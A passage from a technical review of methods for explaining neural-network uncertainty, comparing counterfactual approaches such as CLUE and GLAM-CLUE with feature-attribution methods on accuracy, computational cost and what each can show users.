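They also state that their split leaves out epistemic uncertainty, citing Wimmer and colleagues. Observational uncertainty may look similar because it also comes from a lack of information, but even a perfectly trained agent has it when features are hidden. It disappears once the whole board is visible, however little the agent has trained. So an agent that rarely met a certain position in training may misjudge its chances there, and EXPOSURE would not attribute any uncertainty to that lack of experience.

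## Which methods combine the two approaches or fall between them?

CLUE generates a counterfactual, a version of an uncertain input that the model is confident about, but doesn't measure how much each change mattered. Integrated gradients measures this, but it needs a baseline, and the usual black or white image is a poor one. Using a counterfactual as the baseline could solve both problems.

### Starting from a confident counterfactual

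Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, developed this idea for image classifiers. For an input $x$, their generative version of integrated gradients has five steps:

1. Starting from the encoder's code for $x$, search a VAE's latent space for a code $z'$ whose image resembles $x$ and makes the network almost certain of the class it already predicts. This image is the baseline.
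2. Search again from the same starting point, this time only for resemblance. The result is a code $z$ whose image is a close reconstruction of $x$.
3. Draw a straight line from $z'$ to $z$ in the latent space and decode points along it. The decoded images lead gradually from the baseline to the reconstruction.
4. Integrate the gradient of the entropy along this series of images.
5. Add ordinary integrated gradients along the straight line in pixel space from the reconstruction to $x$ itself.

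The first search minimises

$$d\big(\mu_\theta(z), x\big) + \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j^2 - \lambda \log f_{\hat c}\big(\mu_\theta(z)\big)$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two images, $m$ is the length of the code and $f_{\hat c}$ is the probability of the predicted class. The weight $\lambda$ is large, so confidence takes priority. The middle term penalises codes far from zero, which are rare in the VAE's training and may decode to malformed images.

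CLUE can turn the digit between 4 and 9 into either one. This method must produce a clear 9, because the network gives that class a probability of 52%. Fixing the class also strengthens the weak gradient at the start of the search, because at 52% the slope of $-\log_2 p$ is about −2.8, compared with −0.12 for the entropy. The gap at the top of the digit is black in the input and white in the clear 9, so it can now receive attribution.

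Let $\gamma(\alpha) = \mu_\theta\big(z' + \alpha(z - z')\big)$ be the decoded image at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way. The attribution of pixel $i$ from steps 3 and 4 is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} (z_j - z'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial H(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i(\alpha)}\,\frac{\partial \gamma_i(\alpha)}{\partial z_j}\,d\alpha$$

The first derivative measures how the entropy changes with the pixel, and the second measures how the pixel changes with the code. Together with the factor in front, they give the change in entropy due to pixel $i$ along the path from the baseline to the reconstruction.

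In a two-pixel example, the image's entropy is $0.9\,x_1x_2$ and the code is a single number $z$ that decodes to $(z, z^2)$. The baseline has the code 0 and the reconstruction has the code 1, so the path curves from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The formula gives 0.3 to the first pixel and 0.6 to the second, whereas a straight line between the same two images would give 0.45 to each. The total is 0.9 either way, but the VAE determines the path and therefore how the total is divided between the pixels.

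Suppose the real input is $(1, 0.8)$, which the VAE has reproduced imperfectly as $(1,1)$. The real input has an entropy of 0.72, and the reconstruction has an entropy of 0.9. Only the second pixel changes on the extra straight segment from the reconstruction to the real input, so its attribution falls from 0.6 to 0.42. The two attributions are then 0.3 and 0.42, which add up to the entropy of the real input.

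Completeness holds approximately because the changes along the path add up to the difference in entropy between the input and the baseline, and the baseline's entropy is close to zero. It is not exact because the search leaves a little entropy in the baseline and the method approximates the integral with a sum over 50 steps for greyscale images and 25 for photographs of faces. If the baseline in the example still had an entropy of 0.02, the attributions would add up to 0.70.

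The extra segment also makes the method less vulnerable than CLUE to reconstruction errors. The method attributes uncertainty to the VAE's changes only according to their effect on the entropy, so if the VAE straightens a wobble and this has no effect on the entropy, the change gets no attribution. When the reconstruction error is large, though, the extra segment accounts for most of the uncertainty, and the method becomes ordinary integrated gradients with a reconstruction as its baseline. Perez and colleagues report no significant difference in entropy between the reconstruction and the original in their experiments.

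Fixing the class also has a drawback, because the explanation shows only what separates the digit from a clear 9, not from a clear 4. If retraining changed the prediction from 52% for a 9 to 52% for a 4, the baseline would become a clear 4, and the attributions could move to different pixels even though the uncertainty was the same.

The method can also explain the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the uncertainty separately. One baseline is enough for both, because total entropy is close to zero at the baseline and neither part can exceed it. Perez and colleagues compute the aleatoric attributions directly and subtract them from the total attributions to get the epistemic ones.

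### Results on digits, clothes and faces

Perez and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and CelebA (celebrity photographs). For the photographs, they trained separate networks to recognise smiles, arched eyebrows and bags under the eyes.

The evaluation used two tests. The revealing test starts from a blurred image and restores the sharp pixels in order, beginning with those that most decrease the entropy. A good ranking makes the entropy fall early, which gives a larger area over the entropy curve. The blurring test starts from the original image and blurs the pixels that contribute most to the uncertainty, recording the largest reduction in entropy so far. The table gives this reduction at the 5% point of the curve.

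| Method | MNIST | Fashion | Smiles | Eyebrows | Eye bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative path, counterfactual baseline | 87% | 39% | 32% | 24% | 17% |
| Straight path, counterfactual baseline | 87% | 43% | 18% | 21% | 15% |
| Straight path, black and white baselines | 63% | 22% | 15% | 21% | 15% |
| Straight path, plain baseline | 51% | 20% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| KernelSHAP, counterfactual baseline | 68% | 30% | – | – | – |
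| KernelSHAP | 32% | 22% | – | – | – |
| CLUE | 29% | 8% | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| Blur IG | 10% | 8% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| LIME | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

On the greyscale images, the counterfactual baseline accounts for the whole improvement. With that baseline, a straight path did as well as the generative path on MNIST and slightly better on images of clothes. Perez and colleagues say this is because the baseline is so close to the input that a straight line between them hardly leaves the data manifold. KernelSHAP also improved a lot when it used the counterfactual.

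On eyebrows and eye bags in the face images, by contrast, a counterfactual baseline with a straight path was no better than averaging the results from a black and a white baseline, which needs no generative model. The generative path improved results by a few points on these two tasks and by much more on smiles. Guided integrated gradients, a variant that first changes the pixels with the smallest effect on the entropy, had an even larger drop in performance on faces. With the counterfactual baseline, it removed 83% of the uncertainty on MNIST but only 6% on smiles.

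The revealing test gave mostly similar results. The generative path scored 0.74 on smiles, compared with 0.60 for the straight path from the counterfactual, 0.35 for CLUE and 0.23 for LIME. On eyebrows, it scored 0.43, close to the 0.42 for the straight path from black and white baselines. Every method scored above 0.95 on MNIST, so the test does little to distinguish them there.

CLUE's low scores should be interpreted with caution. Perez and colleagues turned the image CLUE produces into a ranking by comparing its pixels with those of the original. This treats every blurred edge in the VAE's output as important, which distorts the ranking especially on photographs. CLUE did much better on MNIST in the blurring test by Wang, Joshi and colleagues, which measured only epistemic uncertainty and tuned the blur to each image. Perez and colleagues instead used the weakest blur that made fully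 blurred images as uncertain as possible, and found that a much stronger blur lowered every method's score. Schiller and Chiaburu applied eight metrics to uncertainty attributions and concluded that no single metric is enough to judge them.

The size of the VAE mattered less than it does for CLUE. On MNIST, the reduction at the 5% point was 74% with a code of 4 numbers, 85% with 8 and 88% with 128. Very large codes did no harm, which Perez and colleagues attribute to the penalty on codes far from zero. They tested this only on the two greyscale datasets, not on the faces, where the generative path is needed.

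This method therefore adds a number for each pixel to CLUE's output, but it shares CLUE's main drawback, the need for a VAE that can produce realistic inputs. It also runs two searches for every explanation, where CLUE runs one.

Researchers have since developed both parts of the idea for explaining predictions. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses counterfactuals from a VAE or a diffusion model as baselines for medical data, and can average over several of them. Zhang (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, chooses the attribution path by training a generative model to carry a distribution of reference inputs to the data with as little movement as possible. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, make the counterfactual first and then assign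 importance scores to named properties of the image, which requires a dataset that describes those properties. Any of these methods could probably be adapted to uncertainty by replacing the class score with the entropy.

### Masking features and filling them in

U-FIDO selects features as an attribution method does, but shows the result as a counterfactual. Antorán and colleagues adapted it from FIDO, an earlier method for explaining predictions, to compare with CLUE. U-FIDO looks for a set of features that, if replaced with more typical values, would make the network confident.

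Each feature has a mask value $b_u$, which is 1 if the feature keeps its value and 0 if the method replaces it. The new input is

$$x_c(b) = b \odot x_0 + (1-b) \odot \mathbb{E}\big[x_B \mid x_{U\setminus B}\big]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature, $B$ is the set of replaced features and $U\setminus B$ is the set of those that stay. The expectation is the average value of the replaced features, given the ones that stay. It comes from a conditional generative model, a VAE trained to fill in any missing part of an input from the rest.

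U-FIDO gives each feature a probability and draws random masks from these probabilities, because a 784-pixel image has $2^{784}$ possible masks, too many to try. It then adjusts the probabilities to lower the sum of the filled-in inputs' average uncertainty and a penalty on the mask. The penalty's weight controls the trade-off between removing uncertainty and staying close to the original.

Suppose a loan model is uncertain about a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment. U-FIDO could replace the years of employment with the average for someone of that age and income, perhaps 2 years, and leave everything else unchanged. CLUE passes the whole application through its decoder, so every number may change slightly. U-FIDO therefore avoids reconstruction error in the features it keeps, and its learned probabilities indicate which features matter.

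However, U-FIDO chooses only which features to replace, and the generative model fills in their new values. If U-FIDO masks the gap in the digit between 4 and 9, the rest of the digit fits both classes about equally well, so the average fill-in is a grey bridge that leaves the gap neither open nor closed. The network may remain just as uncertain. CLUE can close the gap completely because it chooses the new values by their effect on the uncertainty.

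U-FIDO still needs a generative model that can handle every combination of missing features, and it needs a new search for each input. Antorán and colleagues found that it worked well on data with few features, but the random masks made the search less reliable as the number of features grew.

### Using the classifier's own uncertainty to keep images realistic

In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, Schut, Costabello and colleagues (2021) make realistic counterfactuals without an auxiliary generative model. Their method alters an input to change the model's prediction, for example from a 9 to a 4. It uses uncertainty only to keep the result realistic and clear, and doesn't explain the uncertainty itself. The method is still relevant because it suggests a way to do without CLUE's VAE.

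A good counterfactual for class $y'$ should be a likely example of that class. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x' \mid y') \propto p(y' \mid x')\,p(x')$$

The classifier estimates the first factor. A generative model would normally estimate the second, how common inputs like $x'$ are. Schut and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty can replace the generative model, since this uncertainty is low near the training data and grows away from it. They use aleatoric uncertainty to detect ambiguous images.

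They measure both with the entropy of an ensemble's average prediction. This entropy is 0 when the average probability of the target class is 1, so they don't need a separate entropy term. They raise the average probability of the target class until it reaches 99%. With 50 networks in the ensemble, no network can then give the target class a probability of 0, because the average would be at most 98%.

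The search works directly on the features. At each step, it finds the feature whose change would most improve the prediction and alters it by a fixed amount. For MNIST, this amount is a fifth of the range from black to white, and each pixel can change at most five times. Schut and colleagues adapted the search from an attack designed to fool classifiers. To keep it from producing the deceptive noise typical of such attacks, they also train the ensemble on deliberately misleading images, which makes its gradients follow the visible strokes more closely.

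Schut and colleagues measured realism by how well an autoencoder trained on the target class could rebuild the counterfactual, relative to a second autoencoder. Lower scores are better. On MNIST, their method scored 0.98, compared with 1.11 for the original attack and 1.12 for a method by Van Looveren and Klaise that uses an autoencoder. It also scored better on datasets of breast tumours and Boston house prices, but its changes there were about twice as large as either rival's. Schut and colleagues could not reproduce the better results that Van Looveren and Klaise had reported for their own method on the tumour data.

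The strokes in the images are visibly less smooth than in real digits because the search changes single pixels. The method also shifts the computation to an ensemble (50 networks for MNIST and 20 for the tabular data), although the benefit levelled off at about ten networks. Someone who already uses an ensemble to measure uncertainty needs little extra computation.

This method could explain uncertainty if the target were the currently predicted class. The search would then change the ambiguous 9 until the whole ensemble accepted it as a 9. Schut and colleagues did not test this, and it may be unreliable because the network's uncertainty would be both what is being explained and the only check on whether the explanation is realistic. If the ensemble is wrongly confident about an unrealistic image, the method has no other way to reject it. Antorán and colleagues found such images by following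 the gradient of a Bayesian network, though that network lacked the ensemble's training on misleading images.

*AVCG* (Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin, 2026) also uses a distribution over plausible models to find counterfactuals whose changed predictions remain valid after retraining. It trains a generator to produce each counterfactual in a single pass, which removes the need for a search but still requires an extra model.

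### Reconstruction error as the explanation

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) explains uncertainty using reconstruction error, which in CLUE can hide the real explanation. The method treats the first layers of the prediction network as an encoder and trains a decoder to rebuild the input $x$ from the encoder's output. The Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimate (RUE) is the sum of the errors over all features, and each feature's error is its share of the uncertainty. The reasoning is that both the decoder and the prediction network should do badly on inputs unlike their training data.

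This treats all features alike, including those that hardly affect the prediction. A second version, egRUE, therefore weights each error by the feature's importance:

$$\sigma_e(x) = \sum_j \omega_j\,|x_j - \hat x_j|, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_k |\phi_k|}$$

Here $\hat x$ is the reconstruction and $\phi_j$ is the attribution of the prediction to feature $j$. The attributions are computed with expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many training examples as baselines. Suppose three features have errors of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 and weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. RUE is 1.0, and the first feature contributes most. egRUE is 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.26, and the second feature contributes most.

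egRUE needs no search and took 0.002 seconds per input. Wang, Duell and colleagues say that, unlike CLUE, it avoids auxiliary generative models. This is true in that it never shows an invented input, but its decoder is still an additional network that has to learn what inputs look like.

A more serious limitation is that egRUE explains an uncertainty score that it defines itself, not the network's entropy or an ensemble's disagreement. The shares add up exactly because the score is defined as their sum. If digits that could be read as either 4 or 9 were common in the training data, the decoder could reconstruct them well, and egRUE would be low even though the network's prediction was split between the two classes. The method seems better suited to unfamiliar inputs than to noisy labels.

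The weights can also mislead, because they measure importance for the prediction rather than for its uncertainty. In the earlier regression example, where $\mu = 4x_3$ and $\sigma^2 = 1 + x_1^2 + x_1x_2$, all the weight goes to $x_3$, so egRUE could never identify $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the features that cause the noise.

Wang, Duell and colleagues prove that the prediction error is at most a constant multiple of the score. The proof assumes a network with linear activations and invertible weights, which practical networks don't have. Such a bound would also imply that the network is always right about a patient whose data the decoder rebuilds perfectly, which can't be true when patients with identical data have different outcomes.

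egRUE was tested on records of lung and colorectal cancer from a health study in Singapore, on retinal scans and on images of blood cells. On both sets of images, it correlated better with the network's error than any of the standard uncertainty measures tested. On the patient records, plain entropy did almost as well as egRUE for lung cancer, with a correlation of 0.68 against 0.69, and better for colorectal cancer, with 0.70 against 0.60.

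The evidence for the explanations is weaker. On the colorectal data, the network performed better and more steadily when retrained without the features egRUE ranked as most uncertain than without those RUE ranked as most uncertain. In a similar removal test on blood cells, egRUE scored 0.148, and a version using integrated gradients instead of expected gradients scored 0.144. These tests only compare versions of the same method, so they don't show whether egRUE explains uncertainty better than CLUE or an attribution of the entropy.

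One of their examples shows how easily a user can read too much into the numbers. The network wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank but was otherwise healthy. The method attributed about half of the uncertainty, 0.48 out of 0.916, to the feature "smoker". An oncologist concluded that the network needed data on how much he smoked. This is sensible medical advice, but the 0.48 only means that smoking mattered to the prediction and that the decoder reconstructed this feature badly.

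Wang, Duell and colleagues also asked five medical experts about nine blood-cell predictions. When the experts saw only the prediction and its uncertainty score, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 answers. The explanation tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones with high uncertainty, but its effect on wrong predictions with low uncertainty was mixed. In four answers, the explanation made the expert more confident in a wrong prediction, because the highlighted regions matched the expert's own doubts.

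## How much does each kind of explanation cost?

Explaining uncertainty takes computation and labor for four tasks: obtaining the uncertainty estimate, training any extra model, computing each explanation, and tuning and maintaining the whole system. Training happens once, but each input needs its own explanation, so the method that requires the least computation for ten inputs may not be the most efficient for a million.

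### Costs before the first explanation

Estimating uncertainty can itself take a lot of computation and storage. Antorán and colleagues trained their Bayesian network for MNIST by going through the training data 625 times. After the first 25 rounds, they saved the weights every second round, for a total of 300 sets. The network has two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons, so each set contains roughly 2.4 million weights, and all 300 take up about 2.9 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. An ensemble of five networks requires five training runs but only five passes per prediction. Dropout requires just one trained network, though Mikriukov and colleagues run each input through it 50 times to estimate the uncertainty.

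Explaining epistemic uncertainty requires computing an estimate of this kind, whether the explanation is a counterfactual or an attribution. VFA avoids this extra computation because it explains only aleatoric uncertainty, which a single network can estimate. Iversen and colleagues point out that adding a variance output to an already trained network is useful when the network is too large to retrain from scratch.

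CLUE also needs its VAE. For MNIST, the encoder and decoder have six convolutional blocks each, which makes the VAE deeper than the classifier it helps explain. Integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation need no extra model. InfoSHAP's regression variant needs a second model for the residuals, but this can be a collection of decision trees, which usually takes much less computation to train than a VAE.

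### Counting passes through the network

The computation needed for one explanation depends mainly on how many times the method runs the network. To explain the digit between 4 and 9 using all 300 stored sets of weights, CLUE needs 300 forward passes per iteration to compute the uncertainty and 300 backward passes to compute its gradient. If it reaches the limit of 35 iterations, it needs 10,500 of each.

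| Method | Kind of pass | 300 weight sets | One network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE, 35 iterations | Forward and backward | 10,500 | 35 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | Forward and backward | 15,000 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP, 1,000 samples | Forward | 300,000 | 1,000 |
| Relevance propagation on a variance output | Forward and backward | – | 1 |

These figures are calculated from published settings, not measured. They leave out training the VAE, the passes through its decoder (up to 35 forward and 35 backward), any restarts of the search, and the time saved by processing many inputs in one batch.

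Feature attribution doesn't need a generative model, but sampling-based attribution can take more computation per input than CLUE. A backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass when it computes only the gradient with respect to the input. CLUE's forward and backward passes are therefore equivalent to about 21,000 forward passes, and KernelSHAP needs about 14 times as many.

Even 1,000 samples are few for KernelSHAP if every pixel counts as a feature, because the linear model it fits then has 784 coefficients. Grouping the pixels into larger segments reduces the number of coefficients but gives a coarser explanation. The count is also based on replacing missing pixels with those of a single black image. For models other than decision trees, Mikriukov and colleagues use 100 background examples instead. Evaluating every sample with each example would bring the total to 30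 million passes.

Relevance propagation on a variance output needs far less computation than any other method in the table. It takes one forward and one backward pass, compared with CLUE's 10,500 of each. Using one network instead of 300 weight sets cuts the number of passes by a factor of 300, and avoiding a search cuts it by the remaining factor of 35. Much of VFA's saving therefore comes from using a single network, not from using attribution. On the same variance network, CLUE would need at most 35 passes in each direction, while KernelSHAP would need 1,000 forward passes. Iversen and colleagues acknowledge that VFA inherits the computational demands of whichever attribution method it uses.

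The comparison with a single network still somewhat understates how much computation CLUE needs, because the decoder also runs at every iteration. One decoder pass adds little to the total when there are 300 weight sets, but with a single small network, the decoder may take more time than the network itself.

Explaining epistemic uncertainty with relevance propagation can still take little compute if the ensemble is small. For ten networks, the covariance method described earlier requires ten forward and ten backward passes, plus a small calculation on the resulting attributions.

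Generating several counterfactuals with CLUE multiplies the computation required. Five full-length searches for the same digit would take 52,500 passes in each direction. In their δ-CLUE experiments, Ley and colleagues ran 100 searches of 30 iterations for each digit, which would take 900,000 passes in each direction with all 300 weight sets. They also tried decoding 100 random codes near the original without searching. This was faster but produced much worse counterfactuals, so they suggest using random codes only to find good starting points.

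How long a user waits depends on whether the passes can run at the same time, as well as on how many there are. Integrated gradients can evaluate all 50 points on its path at once, because they are known in advance. CLUE has to finish each iteration before starting the next. It can process many inputs in parallel, which helps someone analysing a whole dataset, but not someone waiting for an explanation of one input.

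### Measured running times

Ley and colleagues measured an average of 4.68 seconds of processor time for one CLUE counterfactual on MNIST. Most of this time went into evaluating the Bayesian network's uncertainty, and they caution that the figure may not be representative of other models. Wang, Joshi and colleagues reported 6.93 seconds for CLUE, about 20 times as long as UA-Backprop took. They used a different network and implementation, so times are only worth comparing within each study.

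CLUE can be slow even without a Bayesian network. Iversen and colleagues tested uncertainty explanations on 64-by-64-pixel images, each containing one digit that set the mean of the target and another that set its noise. They ran CLUE on only 40% of their 100,000 test images "due to its high runtime". Their model was a single network with a mean output and a variance output, so hundreds of weight sets can't explain the runtime. The decoder and the separate search for each image are more likely causes. For the Shapley values in this experiment, they used DeepSHAP, which passes contributions back through the network and so avoids KernelSHAP's many samples.

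The restriction does little harm to the benchmark, because 40,000 images are more than enough for an average. It would be a bigger problem in a system that had to explain every uncertain prediction as it arrived. Iversen and colleagues don't report the running time in seconds, so we can't tell how far CLUE was from being fast enough for that.

### Learning one change for a whole group

GLAM-CLUE, short for "global amortised CLUE", replaces the separate searches with one change that it learns in advance. Ley and colleagues divide the training data by class, and then into inputs on which the network is certain and inputs on which it is uncertain. For the uncertain 4s, for example, they look for a single shift $t$ in the VAE's latent space that turns them into certain 4s. The shift minimises

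$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \lambda_t \lVert t \rVert_1 + \frac{1}{|Z_u|}\sum_{z \in Z_u}\;\min_{x \in X_c}\big\lVert \mu_\theta(z+t) - x\big\rVert_2^2$$

where $Z_u$ contains the codes of the uncertain 4s and $X_c$ contains the images of the certain ones. The second term measures how far each shifted and decoded image is from the nearest certain 4. The first term keeps the shift small, so that the counterfactual stays close to the original.

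Suppose the code is a single number, the certain 4s have codes near 3, and two uncertain 4s have codes 1.0 and 1.4. A shift of 1.8 moves these two codes to 2.8 and 3.2, where the decoder should produce clear 4s. To explain a new uncertain 4, the method encodes it, adds 1.8 and decodes the result.

GLAM-CLUE took 0.0238 seconds per digit on average, almost 200 times faster than CLUE. For all the uncertain 4s in the test set, CLUE needed 220 seconds and GLAM-CLUE about one second. On the credit data, GLAM-CLUE was 186 times faster. It is this much faster because it uses the slow Bayesian network only to sort the data into certain and uncertain inputs beforehand, not to produce the counterfactual.

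Learning a shift took 17.6 seconds on average, about as long as four CLUE searches. GLAM-CLUE therefore saves time from the fourth explanation onwards, not counting the time spent sorting the data. However, the results were better when the method learned from CLUE counterfactuals of the uncertain training digits rather than from real certain digits. At 4.68 seconds each, 300 of these counterfactuals would take about 23 minutes to produce, and the method would save time only after roughly 300 further explanations.

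With this better training, the counterfactuals were about as good as CLUE's on uncertainty and distance from the original. The network classified 98% of the shifted 4s as 4s, compared with 87% of CLUE's counterfactuals. CLUE was free to turn an uncertain 4 into another digit, so its lower percentage isn't a failure.

GLAM-CLUE's explanations are no longer specific to the individual input. If the network is uncertain about one 4 because its top is nearly closed and about another because its stem is crooked, GLAM-CLUE applies the same shift to both. Both results may look convincing, but they show what uncertain 4s typically lack rather than what made the network uncertain about each one. The method is therefore better suited to giving an overview of a group than to explaining a single decision.

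A single shift can also fail to work for every input in a group. If the two uncertain 4s in the example had the codes 1 and 5, one would need a shift of 2 and the other a shift of −2. Ley and colleagues suggest splitting such a group into clusters or learning a more complex mapping, although the mapping would be harder to interpret as a summary. In preliminary trials on Synbols, a dataset of printed characters, they tried a simpler shift, the difference between the average certain input and the average uncertain input. The results were almost incoherent, which they attribute to black-on-white and white-on-black characters cancelling out in the average.

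The method also requires the class of the input, which is uncertain for an ambiguous digit. One can try the shift for every class and keep the best result, but choosing it requires running the network again on each one. With ten classes and 300 weight sets, this takes 3,000 forward passes, which offsets part of the computation saved.

### Explaining only some of the inputs

Another way to save computation is to explain fewer inputs, as Antorán and colleagues do when they reserve CLUE for roughly the most uncertain 20%. Mikriukov and colleagues give a formula for the saving from this kind of selection. If an uncertainty estimate takes $m$ model evaluations, an explanation takes $d$, and a fraction $\nu$ of the inputs gets no explanation, then the cost relative to explaining everything is

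$$q = \frac{m}{d} + (1-\nu)$$

In an example that uses LIME with 5,000 samples and a dropout network with 50 passes, estimating uncertainty adds only 1% to the computation. Skipping LIME for half of the inputs therefore reduces the total to 51% of the computation needed to run LIME on all of them.

For an explanation of uncertainty, each of the $d$ evaluations already includes every ensemble member, so the first term becomes $1/d$. With 35 iterations and 80% of the inputs left out, CLUE's relative compute is $1/35 + 0.2$, or about 23%. Selection saves much less with relevance propagation, because the forward pass that produces the variance is about half of the compute. Mikriukov and colleagues note that selection may not be worth the added complexity when the explanation method takes little compute.

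Mikriukov and colleagues' own study of uncertainty gating examines explanations of predictions. It selects the opposite end of the data, withholding explanations where epistemic uncertainty is high. To test this under mixed conditions, they added noise at ten levels to 500 test inputs from each dataset. They counted an explanation as stable if its feature ranking had a Kendall's $\tau$ of at least 0.7 with the ranking for the clean input. The table shows the results for random forests when they withheld explanations for the more uncertain half of the inputs.

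| Dataset | Stable among those kept | Share of all stable explanations kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 73.5% | 57.0% |
| Dry beans | 99.6% | 61.4% |
| Rice varieties | 100% | 57.0% |

On the bean and rice data, almost all the explanations that remain are stable, but many stable ones are withheld. The rice figures imply that about 88% of the explanations were stable before any selection, so about three quarters of the withheld ones would have been stable too. Withholding only 10% of the rice explanations kept 96.2% of the stable ones, and 93.7% of the remaining explanations were stable. This milder setting seems better for rice unless computation is very scarce. On the wine data, the uncertainty varied less between inputs and was a weaker guide to stability.

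Mikriukov and colleagues calculated the reductions in computation from the formula rather than from measured running times. If a model has no uncertainty estimate that is quick to compute, they substitute a random forest trained on the same task. They warn that the forest may be unreliable where its decision boundary differs from the model's.

Antorán and colleagues' proposal also provides an explanation for every input, since ordinary attribution explains the predictions for the confident 80%. If KernelSHAP explained those predictions with the settings in the first table, it would use 240,000 forward passes per input, averaged over all inputs. CLUE would use the equivalent of 4,200, or less than 2% of the total. Replacing KernelSHAP with a faster method would therefore save much more computation than speeding up CLUE.

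### Tuning and maintenance

Generative counterfactuals also take people's time, which is harder to count. Antorán and colleagues chose the size of the VAE's code, the distance weight and the uncertainty threshold separately for each dataset. Codes ranged from 4 numbers for law-school records to 20 for MNIST. The entropy threshold was 0.2 for the data on reoffending and 0.5 for credit defaults and digits. δ-CLUE adds a radius to these settings, and GLAM-CLUE adds a weight on the size of its shift. Someone also has to check that the VAE preserves the details that make the network uncertain.

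Attribution has fewer settings than generative counterfactuals, but users still have to choose them. Integrated gradients needs a baseline and a number of steps, and KernelSHAP needs background data and a number of samples. Relevance propagation needs a suitable rule for each type of layer, so a new architecture may require new code. With VFA, users also have to check that the variance output is still well calibrated whenever the network or the data change.

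When the network is retrained, CLUE can keep its VAE, but GLAM-CLUE has to sort the data again and relearn its shifts, because the retrained network may be uncertain about different inputs. If the kind of input also changes, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner, the VAE will probably need retraining too.

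## What can one kind of explanation show that the other cannot?

An explanation that takes less computation can replace one that takes more only if it gives the user the same information. A counterfactual is a second input to compare with the original, while an attribution is a set of numbers about the original, so a user can learn different things from them even when both are accurate.

### Showing what is missing

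The digit could be a 4 or a 9 because it lacks a stroke across the top. CLUE can draw this stroke, so the reader sees where the ink should go, how thick it would be and that the result is a 9. A heat map can at best mark the black pixels in the gap, and only if the baseline isn't black there too. The reader then has to work out what belongs there.

A feature attribution gives each feature a single number, which can't show what every other value of that feature would do. This matters little for a greyscale image, since a black pixel can only get brighter, but it matters more for features with many possible values. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 63-year-old service worker whom a model predicts to earn less than $50,000. The confidence score, defined as the difference between the two class probabilities, is 57.8%,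 so the model gives the lower income a probability of about 79%. The score would be 42.1% if the person worked in a skilled specialty and 30.1% if they were a manager. An attribution could show how much the person's occupation contributes to the score, but not how the score would change with each of the other occupations.

On the other hand, an attribution keeps the user's attention on the real input. Wang, Duell and colleagues consider this an advantage in medicine, where a generated image might differ from the patient's in ways that don't matter to the diagnosis. In one of their examples, the heat map marked the nucleus of a white blood cell. The nucleus had an indented shape typical of an immature granulocyte but not of a mature neutrophil. A haematologist would know what was unusual about the shape, but someone without that knowledge would learn more from a counterfactual showing the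 same cell with an unambiguous nucleus.

### Several features and several answers

Antorán and colleagues show how a counterfactual can change several features together, using COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants for predicting who will reoffend. Their network was uncertain about an African-American woman over 45, charged with a felony, who had one prior conviction. They ran CLUE from several starting points and got four candidates. (The table leaves out two features that never changed.)

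| | Original | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Over 45 | Over 45 | 25–45 | 25–45 | 25–45 |
| Sex | Female | Female | Male | Male | Female |
| Race | African-American | African-American | African-American | African-American | Asian |
| Charge | Felony | Misdemeanour | Misdemeanour | Felony | Felony |
| Prior convictions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncertainty below threshold | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

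Candidate A changes only her criminal record, and C changes only her age and sex. Either set of changes makes the network confident. B makes both, so a reader who saw only B couldn't tell that one set would have been enough. D doesn't make the network confident, although it has the same age range as C. The two differ in sex and race, so either the change of sex helped in C or the change of race hurt in D. We can't tell which from these candidates, or whether changing the prior conviction alone would have been enough in A.

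Elsewhere in the paper, Antorán and colleagues write that the predicted class on COMPAS depends only on age and prior convictions, and that CLUE changes only the other features. The second claim can't be true of every case, because all four candidates here change either age or prior convictions.

An ordinary attribution would not show that there are two alternatives. Suppose a network's uncertainty about a person is 0.8 and falls to 0 if both the criminal record and the demographic details change to their baseline values. The table shows three ways the uncertainty could respond if only one of them changes.

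| | Only record changes | Only demographics change | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either change is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Each change removes half | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Both changes are necessary | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three cases because they average over the orders in which the features can change. A user who sees more than one counterfactual could distinguish the cases. An attribution method that also measures interactions, such as the covariance method with its off-diagonal entries, would also allow this, but a plain list of each feature's share leaves the interactions out.

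### Do attribution methods need a chosen class?

In an appendix, Antorán and colleagues argue that attribution methods are poorly suited to uncertain inputs. They ran LIME and KernelSHAP on ten digits about which their Bayesian network was uncertain, with 1,000 samples per explanation and a black image as the SHAP baseline. For each digit, they show separate heat maps for the three most likely classes. They object first that a user has to choose a class to explain, which is awkward when several classes are about equally likely.

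This objection is fair for class probabilities, but it doesn't apply when the output to explain is the uncertainty itself. If a network considers only 4 and 9, the attributions for 4 are those for 9 with the signs reversed, and neither map specifically explains the network's indecision. But if a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, there is only one entropy to explain, about 1.46 bits. Regression has no classes, and Iversen and colleagues apply the attribution tool to the variance output.

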